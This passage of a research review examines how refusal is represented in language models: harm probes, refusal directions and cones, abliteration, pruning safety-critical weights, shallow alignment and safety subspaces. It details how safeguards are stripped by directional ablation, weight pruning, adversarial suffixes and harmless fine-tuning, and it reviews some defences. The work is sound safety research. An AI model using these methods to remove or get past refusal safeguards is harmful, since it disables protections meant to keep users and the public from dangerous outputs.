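The results are less clear when the training data are harmful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six chat models on harmful answers until they almost never refused, then applied frozen probes at the end of the template. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but with the original threshold the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 measurements. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts. On three base models that had never learned to refuse, AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, nearly as high as on the chat models built from them. The signal that remains after the attack may therefore come mostly from the general representation of a request that a model forms in pretraining, and part of it may reflect the wording of the prompts.

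Fine-tuning differs from directional ablation. It changes many weights at once, and in Cao and colleagues' models it also moved the activations at the last token of the request, though mostly in ways that did not affect the probe. Llorente-Saguer offers more direct evidence about ablation, from base, chat and abliterated versions of four small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. Probes detected harmful requests almost equally well in the chat and abliterated versions, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. These probes used the largest value of each activation entry across all the tokens of the request, rather than the activations at a single token.

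The results depend on which tokens the activations are read from. In the chat versions, the harm direction found across the request's tokens was about 73° from the one found at the end of the template. Llorente-Saguer removed the end-of-template direction and trained new probes. Their AUROC dropped by 0.19 to 0.40 at the end of the template (from 0.999 to 0.601 in the Llama model), but changed by at most 0.02 across the request's tokens. Removing this direction can therefore make harm much harder to detect with a linear probe just before the answer begins, while barely affecting detection from the request itself. The models were small and the requests were in plain English, so the result may not hold for large models or disguised requests.

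### The knowledge behind a refusal

A model that refuses a question may still retain the answer it would have given. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested three chat models with 2 to 9 billion weights on questions that the models often refuse, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used jailbreaks to get numerical answers. Then they gave the model a neutral sentence, saying only that a document described the country or occupation, and trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the activation at the sentence's last token.

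The correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken answers exceeded 0.8 in every model for the average IQ of a country. For most attributes, it was about 0.7 in the largest model and lower in the smaller ones. Probes for political figures and invented names were much less successful. These results are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best. The probes also predict what the model would say rather than what is true, and many of these quantities have no reliable true value.

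Some probes trained on a base model also worked on the chat version, which suggests that training the model to refuse had left this information in place. Shrivastava and Holtzman then looked for signs that the chat models use it. They had the models compare pairs, such as two occupations, and turned thousands of choices into a ranking. For the largest model, the ranking of occupations by IQ had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. This is consistent with the model using the same information in both tasks, but the researchers did not test that by editing the activations, and they also needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons.

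All the probes predicted numbers, so their results don't show how much of a refused set of instructions a linear probe could recover. Jailbreaks and abliteration, however, already show that models keep a good deal of the knowledge in such instructions.

### The link from recognition to refusal

If models usually still recognise harm when they stop refusing, the connection between recognition and refusal is the fragile part. In the toy model, reducing w from 1 to 0.4 gives harmful requests a refusal signal of 0.4. The model then answers all of them, though h is unchanged and r is still higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Cao and colleagues saw much the same combination.

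Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for this connection in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They tested how well a probe could read harm from what each attention or MLP module adds to the residual stream. They also converted the stream into next-token scores z before and after each addition, and calculated the change in

R = log Σ_refusal eᶻ − log Σ_compliance eᶻ,

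where the sums run over tokens typical of refusals and of compliant answers. A module "writes refusal" selectively if it raises R more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

Attention in the early layers contributed most to making harm readable, while MLPs in the late layers did most of the selective writing. Harm was already readable in the base models, and chat training did not consistently make it more readable, but the MLPs' selective writing increased in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing before chat training and 64% after. In six models that reason before answering, harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote little refusal until just before the answer.

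Weng and colleagues also tested the connection by intervening on it. Changing the output of attention in earlier layers shifted the final refusal score, and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift. This is better evidence of a causal link than a probe can provide. But R measures a preference for certain words, so it captures refusal only in the shallow sense that Zhao described. R is also calculated from the middle layers as if they were the last one, so it could miss refusal that they represent in another form.

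*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise attributes the damage from harmless fine-tuning to a fragile route from safety representations to output. It found that refusal suffered much more than two other skills the models had acquired. Outside safety, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* similarly reports that models have a direction for whether a mathematical or coding question is impossible to answer, but often answer such questions anyway because that signal does not connect properly to refusal.

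The distinction between recognising harm and refusing narrows the fifth premise of the argument about linear removal. The conclusion that the safeguard is easy to remove still holds, because abliteration only has to remove refusal, but its success is not evidence that it also removes recognition. Repairing a model might then mean reconnecting refusal to the model's existing recognition of harm, which could take less work than teaching it what is harmful again.

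That would work only if the damaged model still uses the signal. The frozen probes show only that harm is readable in the 138 models, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The steering experiments show that the harmfulness direction can influence a model's verdict, but they used intact models and artificially changed their activations along that direction. None of these studies restored refusal using the harmfulness signal that survived fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues leave that test to future work.

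## How many directions carry refusal, and why so few

Premise 3 is that a model uses few directions. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by ablating one direction per model, but they chose it from a short list of differences in means, so other directions might also have worked. Later searches found many that suppress refusal.

Additional refusal directions make a safeguard harder to remove only if each direction can sustain refusal without the others, so that an attacker has to find and ablate them all. If a model has a hundred refusal directions and ablating any one of them stops refusal, the attacker needs to find only one.

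### Directions found by search

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They kept the model's weights fixed, started from a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it so that ablating it would suppress refusal, adding it would induce refusal, and ablating it would barely affect answers to harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had used the same three criteria to choose among candidate directions, but they could only discard candidates with large side effects, whereas gradient descent can reduce the side effects during the search.

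The search also finds directions in models where the older method yields few usable ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one of the candidate differences in means both induced refusal and had acceptably small side effects.

Across seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, ablating a direction found with gradients suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction. It lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. All 13 models edited by Arditi and colleagues had lost points on that test.

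| Model | Unedited | Difference in means ablated | Gradient-found direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The average loss in truthfulness was 5.6 points with the difference in means and 3.1 with the gradient-found direction, so some of the earlier damage came from how researchers had estimated the direction, not from the loss of refusal itself. But the two methods are not fully independent, because Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target answers and refusals for their search by ablating or adding the difference in means.

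### Concept cones

If two different directions both control refusal, mixtures of them might too. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and the weights λ are positive or zero, but not all zero. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights can't be negative because adding −b₁ to an activation would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

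The researchers optimised the basis vectors and random mixtures of them together, then ablated 256 directions sampled from each cone. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the larger cones were less reliable. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in the smaller models. This may be because wider activations have room for more distinct directions. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model has 5,120 numbers per activation, and the 1.5-billion-weight one has 1,536. Gemma 2 2B seemed to reach its limit at four dimensions. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it, and nearly all directions induced it when added, even in the larger cones.

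A cone shows that the refusal direction is not unique, but it does not show that the model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a network refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, and that harmful requests have the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Ablating (1, 0) turns the harmful activation into (0, 1), which lowers the sum to 1, so the network answers. Ablating (0, 1) or any mixture of the two with positive weights also makes the network answer, because it leaves a sum between 0 and 1. Adding two units of any of these directions to a harmless request makes the network refuse. The quarter-plane is therefore a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though the network's refusals depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂.

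Some evidence suggests that real cones contain more than this. For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept whichever worked best on each request. This suppressed more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of answers with a single direction. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, but its presence with few attempts suggests that different directions fail on different requests.

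### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, which might seem to make them independent. At the layer where the edit happens, they are. If r·v = 0, then

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x,

so ablating v leaves the reading along r exactly as it was. But later layers compute new values from the edited activation, and these can depend on both directions.

Suppose a harmful request has the activation (3, 1), and the next layer has one neuron, which computes max(0, x₁ − 1) and adds the result to the second coordinate. Without an edit, the neuron adds 2 and the activation becomes (3, 3). If the direction (1, 0) is ablated first, the activation is (0, 1) and the neuron adds nothing. Ablating the first direction therefore lowers the second coordinate from 3 to 1, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Because the neuron is non-linear, the effect also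 varies between requests. For a request at (0.5, 1), the neuron adds nothing with or without the edit.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer considered.

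They added a penalty for violating this condition to their search and looked for directions one at a time, each independent of the difference in means and of all those found before. Several of these directions suppressed refusal far better than random ones. Later directions had weaker effects, either because each new constraint made the search harder or because models have only a limited number of such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one. With four or more, the effect exceeded that of ablating the difference in means, though the gains shrank as more directions were added. Combining differences in means from several layers did not produce this improvement. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports that several related directions suppress refusal more than one does.

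The researchers also tested whether prompts alone can affect these directions. They optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, and the suffixes got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Prompts can therefore affect the direction without any edit to the activations, but results from suffixes built for this purpose are weak evidence of how the model treats normal requests.

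Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their results clearly support a weaker claim, that refusal depends on several signals that the model represents separately. In the network that refuses when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, ablating one coordinate doesn't change the other, yet both feed the same sum. A real model could combine independent directions in the same way at a later layer. The researchers also used the same target answers to find every direction, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

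### What different refusals share

The claim that "refusal is mediated by a single direction" is still true in the sense premise 3 requires. In many models, ablating one well-chosen direction removes most refusals of harmful requests, even though other directions would also have worked. The stronger claim that every kind of refusal uses the same direction is only partly true.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some were refusals of harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others were refusals of requests that were too incomplete to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a human being. In Gemma 2 9B, the differences in means for these categories typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few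 pairs were nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models word their refusals. Directions from requests that treated the model as human made it stress that it is not a person, and those from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

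Ablation told the directions apart much better. The table shows the percentage of refused requests, pooled across categories, that the models stopped refusing.

| Model | Weakest single-category direction | Strongest single-category direction | Direction from all categories mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 14.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9 | 73.5 | 87.1 |

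Mixing categories may help so much because averaging their directions keeps what they share and shrinks what is specific to each. Suppose each category's direction were an equal combination of one common direction and a part of its own, perpendicular to the common direction and to the other categories' parts. Any two categories' directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each would lie 45° from the common direction, but the average of all 11 would lie only 17° from it. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, with a small core of features active in all kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to a few.

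Two of their results are hard to reconcile. Ablating the direction from general safety prompts made safety refusals collapse, while 30–50% of the other kinds of refusal remained. In the pooled test, however, ablating that same direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Most of the categories also shared one set of harmless prompts for comparison, so some of the similarity between their directions may come from peculiarities of that set.

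Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the shared comparison set by writing 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another for the number of a real person, which it should not give. Each had its own answerable counterpart. In six models, the direction for lack of knowledge and the direction for safety had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals. The safety direction therefore seems closer than the knowledge direction to what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

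Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is less uniform than refusal of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that ablating one direction in Llama-3.1-8B lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with that direction, and the over-refusal direction differed between tasks such as translating an alarming sentence and judging its sentiment. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction therefore reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, which makes it a poor way to reduce over-refusal. The paper also found that activations varied along more directions on over-refused prompts than on harmful ones, though some of this variation probably reflects the tasks themselves.

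In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety fine-tuning shifted activations in Llama 3 8B. They found a dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller, perpendicular directions that represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions strengthen or weaken the dominant one. A model can therefore take many features of a request into account and still combine them in one direction, where a single edit has a large effect.

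### Refusals that open with the same words

Refusal is concentrated in a few directions, which is surprising because models learn to refuse requests about very different subjects. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes this partly to the training data, in which refusals tend to open with the same words.

In supervised training, developers show the model a harmful request followed by a written refusal and adjust the weights to make each token of the refusal more probable. The first token, r, matters most to this argument. To predict it, the model gives every token k in its vocabulary a score, which is the dot product of the last layer's activation h with an output vector wₖ, plus a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. The loss is −log pᵣ, and the change in h that lowers it fastest points along

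wᵣ − Σ pₖwₖ,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term pulls the activation towards the output vector of the desired token, and the sum pushes it away from what the model currently predicts.

If every refusal begins with "I", wᵣ is the same for a request about explosives as for one about fraud. Training then pushes the activations for both requests in a similar direction, unless the model's predictions for the two differ enough to outweigh the shared term.

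But training moves activations only by changing the weights, so Labunets took one small training step on each example in OLMo 2, a chat model with 1 billion weights, and measured how the activations moved. At a middle layer, training on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while training on non-refusals, including random English words, moved them the opposite way. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, ignoring sign. The model had already learned to refuse, so the test shows what further training would do and gives only indirect evidence of how the direction first arose.

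### Stable rank and the first-token lemma

Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of vectors is. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix M, then

stable rank of M = (sum of the squared entries of M) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Its square is the most that the rows' squared dot products with any one unit vector can add up to. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along a single line, and equals the number of rows if they are perpendicular and equally long.

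Labunets uses this to relate the variety of refusal openings to the geometry of training. Let E be a matrix with one row for each of N refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. Let cₖ be the number of refusals that open with token k.

Every row contains a single 1, so the squared entries of E add up to N. To find σ₁², take any unit vector v with one entry per token. A refusal that opens with token k has the dot product vₖ with it, so the squared dot products add up to

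Σ cₖvₖ².

Because the vₖ² add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the counts and can't exceed the largest count. It equals the largest count when v puts all its weight on the most common opening token. Therefore σ₁² = max cₖ, and

stable rank of E = N / max cₖ.

If all 96 refusals in a dataset open with the same token, the stable rank is 96/96 = 1. If eight tokens open 12 refusals each, it is 96/12 = 8. If one token opens 60 refusals, it is 96/60 = 1.6, even if the other 36 all open differently. A few unusual refusals therefore barely raise the stable rank of a dataset full of stock ones. Varying the phrase doesn't raise it either if the first token stays the same, as in "I cannot" and "I apologize".

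The lemma describes the training targets, and their variety must persist through several transformations to affect activations in the middle of the network. Labunets proves that multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix B changes its stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the largest singular value of B divided by the smallest. This bound is loose, since κ = 3 allows a ninefold change. It also assumes the same B applies to every prompt, which is not true of a transformer.

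Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from between 1 and 16 openings and calculated how the loss would push the activations, without training the model. More openings generally meant a higher stable rank, both at the last layer and at the middle layer used to estimate the refusal direction. The stable rank at the middle layer was between half and about twice that of the targets, so the lemma predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

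### Training with varied openings

Labunets tested whether varied openings make refusal harder to ablate by teaching the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. Separate copies learned from refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, each used about equally often. By the lemma, the targets have a stable rank of 1 with one opening, 8 with eight and 13.3 with sixteen. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer of their refusals.

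For two of the copies, Labunets also repeated the ablation throughout training. It lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with eight openings (22 of 40 questions) and 0.375 with sixteen (15 of 40), a difference of only seven questions. The effect of ablation also faded as training continued, which suggests that it does not depend only on the openings.

The main limitation is that these results come from a single model family at 1 billion weights, far smaller than the models people use for most purposes. Labunets also estimated and tested each direction on the same prompts and ablated only one direction at a time. A higher stable rank means refusal is spread over more directions, so an attacker might respond by ablating several. Labunets does not consider varied openings a complete defence. The number of directions an attacker needs against a model trained to resist repeated ablation is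 a separate question.

The derivation also covers only supervised training on written refusals. OLMo 2's public checkpoints had no working refusal direction before the supervised stage and had one after it. But ablating the direction had a larger effect after the later preference and reinforcement learning stages, which use different losses.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide separate evidence that the way a model learns to refuse shapes its refusal direction. They trained each of three base models, with 8 to 9 billion weights, in three ways on largely the same prompts. The models learned by imitating ordinary safe answers, by imitating answers that contain reasoning about the request before a decision, or from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the refusal direction from the reasoning method differed more from the other two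 than those two did from each other.

In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after training with either of the two methods that don't use reasoning. After training with reasoning, the gap grew gradually through the network. This result is compatible with Labunets's explanation, since an answer that starts with reasoning doesn't start with a stock refusal. But it doesn't directly support that explanation, because a gap can be spread over many layers and still lie along one direction in each layer.

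### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training seems to change what a model predicts mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, so the first token of a refusal probably matters. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Researchers gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers also compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later.

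The base models hardly needed safety training to finish a refusal. The Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, but these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same tendency to continue an answer as it began makes the chat models less safe. Once an answer already contained several harmful tokens, they continued it harmfully more than half the time. Qi and colleagues partly corrected this by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Both chat models are now old, and developers may train newer ones differently.

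Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by the size of the training signal at each token. Their argument follows from the expression for the push on the last activation, which can be rewritten as

(1 − pᵣ)(wᵣ − w̄),

where w̄ is the average output vector of all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives the desired token a probability of 0.01, the first factor is 0.99. If it already expects the token with a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01 and there is almost nothing to learn. A base model rarely expects a refusal to start, but once one has started it can predict much of what follows. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and weaken later in the answer.

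Together with Labunets's results, this suggests why one direction just before the answer begins can have so much influence. Training makes its largest changes at the first few tokens, and those tokens are nearly the same in most refusals.

The later tokens still contribute. Lyu and colleagues prove their result for a base model whose probability for each next token approaches 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, this probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. The factor 1 − pᵣ is then also about 0.5, so the rest of a refusal may add directions that an analysis of the first token alone would miss.

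## Whether safety can be separated from general ability in the weights

Premise 4 is that the directions behind a safeguard are separable from the model's general ability. Ablating the refusal direction lowers scores on standard benchmarks only slightly, which supports the premise, but that test concerns one direction in the activations. Two studies that looked for a separation in the weights seem to contradict each other. One removed a small set of weights that refusal depends on and general ability mostly does not. The other found no directions in weight space that are specific to safety.

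### Cutting out what refusal needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They gave each weight w a score,

|w · ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over a set of example answers, where L is the model's loss on an answer. The score estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. A weight of 0.2 at a point where the loss has a slope of 3 scores 0.6.

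The researchers gave every weight two scores, one for its importance to refusing harmful requests and one for its importance to answering ordinary instructions. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals stopped the 7B model from refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests of reading, science and common sense fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two options and three offer four. Many of the weights that matter for refusals evidently also matter for general ability.

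Wei and colleagues removed only the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing 2.4% of the weights raised the 7B model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 92% and lowered its accuracy to 0.51. They describe the loss of ability as mild, though the model lost about a third of its accuracy above the guessing level. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the 92% may be useless text.

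Removing fewer weights had an effect mainly under attack. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 7B model complied with 6% to 21% of plain requests, but with at least 94% when the researchers added an adversarial suffix and left out the system prompt. Llama-2's long system prompt also prevented much of the harm in Arditi and colleagues' edited models, so leaving it out probably explains part of the difference.

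The second method works on directions in a weight matrix's output, which Wei and colleagues call ranks. Singular value decomposition finds the main output directions for refusals and for ordinary answers. If Πₛ projects onto the first group and Πᵤ onto the second, the edit subtracts

(I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW

from the matrix W. In words, it takes the part of the output that refusals use, and spares whatever lies along the directions for ordinary answers.

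Suppose refusals use the direction (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary answers use (1, 0). The edit takes an output's component along the refusal direction and subtracts only the part perpendicular to the ordinary direction, which here is the second coordinate. A refusal's output of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). An ordinary output of (5, 0) has a component of (1.8, 2.4) along the refusal direction, so it becomes (5, −2.4). Its component along the ordinary direction is still 5, but the output no longer lies along that direction. Orthogonal projection therefore limits the damage to ordinary answers but doesn't prevent it unless the two directions are already perpendicular.

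In the 7B model, removing at most six of 4,096 output directions per matrix raised compliance with plain requests to 71% and left accuracy at about 0.58. Compliance exceeded 90% only in the adversarial tests. The often-quoted figure of 2.5% of ranks is an upper limit, equal to about 100 directions. In the 13B model, most such edits produced 30% to 41% compliance with plain requests, and the one that reached 91% had accuracy about ten points lower than the others.

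Without the projection, removing the most important output direction for refusals cut the 7B model's accuracy to 0.38. Directional ablation also removes one output direction from each matrix, but with almost no loss of general ability, so the choice of direction must matter a lot. A likely reason is that a difference in means cancels whatever harmful and harmless requests share. If the average activation is (10, 1) for harmful requests and (10, 0) for harmless ones, the main direction of the harmful requests is close to (1, 0), which both kinds use, while the difference in means is (0, 1).

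### Heads that can read harm

The same study offers evidence on whether the model uses the information that probes can decode from it. Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half the probes were more than 95% accurate on held-out instructions, and the worst reached 78%. The researchers then removed between 10 and 300 of the heads with the best probes. At the same level of remaining ability, this weakened refusal less than removing the weights chosen by set difference.

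Being able to read harm from a component is thus a poor guide to whether refusal depends on it, as expected when probes can read harm accurately from so many heads. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to probes, because a head is a large block of weights, while the set difference could pick single weights anywhere, including in the MLPs, where safety and general ability overlapped less than in attention. Part of the set difference's advantage may come from this finer selection rather than from how it scored importance.

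### Whether there is one set of safety weights

Safety can also be separated from general ability in at least one newer model. *SafeSeek* (2026) found a sparse set of components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 53.9% to 52.5%.

The weights selected by Wei and colleagues' scoring vary with the harmful requests used, so their results don't establish that a model has one fixed set of safety weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the scoring with ten different sets of harmful requests. For the score described above, 28% to 46% of the weights that appeared in any selection appeared in all ten, across four models. After they removed the weights that ordinary answers need, this fell to between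 15% and 26%.

These ratios can be low even when the selections mostly overlap, because a weight that appears in only one of the ten lowers them. If every selection shared 80% of its weights with all the others and the remaining 20% were unique to it, the ratio would be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. The selections could therefore share a sizeable core. Li and colleagues did not test whether removing only the shared weights would break refusal, which would have been the most useful check. Still, the drop in the ratios after removing the ordinary weights suggests that the weights specific to safety depend most on the examples.

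*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to look instead for weights that help a model write harmful answers. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers in three Llama and Qwen models, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. The edited models mostly kept their general ability, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

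Two controls make it less likely that the method would find a separation wherever it was applied. First, the method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly as safety. Second, the separation in OLMo 3 grew as alignment training went on. Up through supervised training, it disappeared once refusal was disabled, but from preference training onwards it persisted. Safety training seems to create part of the separability.

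### Freezing the weights that matter

If a few weights carry the safeguard, a developer might try to preserve it by freezing those weights during later training. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning the 7B model on ordinary, harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
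|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of the safeguard even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Li and colleagues note that other studies define the critical weights differently and report that freezing them does preserve safety, so the negative result may not hold for every method.

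Such fine-tuning also damages general ability. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 everyday instructions raised harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4% and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%, while its harmful compliance rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

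### The search for a safety subspace

A more refined defence would let the weights change, but only in certain directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind such defences in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version. Singular value decomposition again gives the main directions of this difference, which is where a safety subspace should be if alignment training created one. They also trained versions of some models only for safety, since ordinary chat training teaches much besides refusal.

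The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Then they kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the alignment subspace. This subspace held the same share of the change from harmful answers as of the change from maths, and no more of either than a random subspace of the same size. But the part in the alignment subspace affected behaviour more than the part in the random subspace.

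Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify both useful and harmful learning. The table uses their scores for subspaces containing a quarter of all directions. A value of 0% means the model behaved as it did before fine-tuning, and 100% means the projected change had the full effect.

| Model | Maths, alignment subspace | Maths, random subspace | Harm, alignment subspace | Harm, random subspace |
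|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The symmetry is clear in the two smallest models. In the three larger models, the alignment subspace accounts for far more of the harmful effect than a random subspace does, while the differences in maths are small enough to come from rounding. This looks like a partial separation, but a judge model rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, and the gaps on that scale are modest.

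**Contaminated fine-tuning.** A defender needs to filter a single weight change that contains both useful and harmful learning. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the alignment subspace. When this removed half of all directions, the harm score of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 1.99 to 1.69, compared with 1.47 for the original chat model. Its maths accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.65, losing most of its gain over the original 0.61. In Llama 2 7B, harm fell from 3.08 to 2.15 and maths accuracy from 0.30 to 0.25. Removing half of a random set of directions gave the same two scores, so the property that distinguished the alignment subspace in the projection test did not help to filter out harm.

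**Overlap between updates.** The safety subspace might still lie somewhere else, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight changes directly. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces, with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

(sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so one would expect them to share a subspace. They overlapped more than chance, but in no layer of any model was theirs the largest overlap. For the chat models, the useful and harmful changes typically overlapped most. This may owe something to their common origin, since both began from the same chat model and used the same training procedure, while alignment began from the base model.

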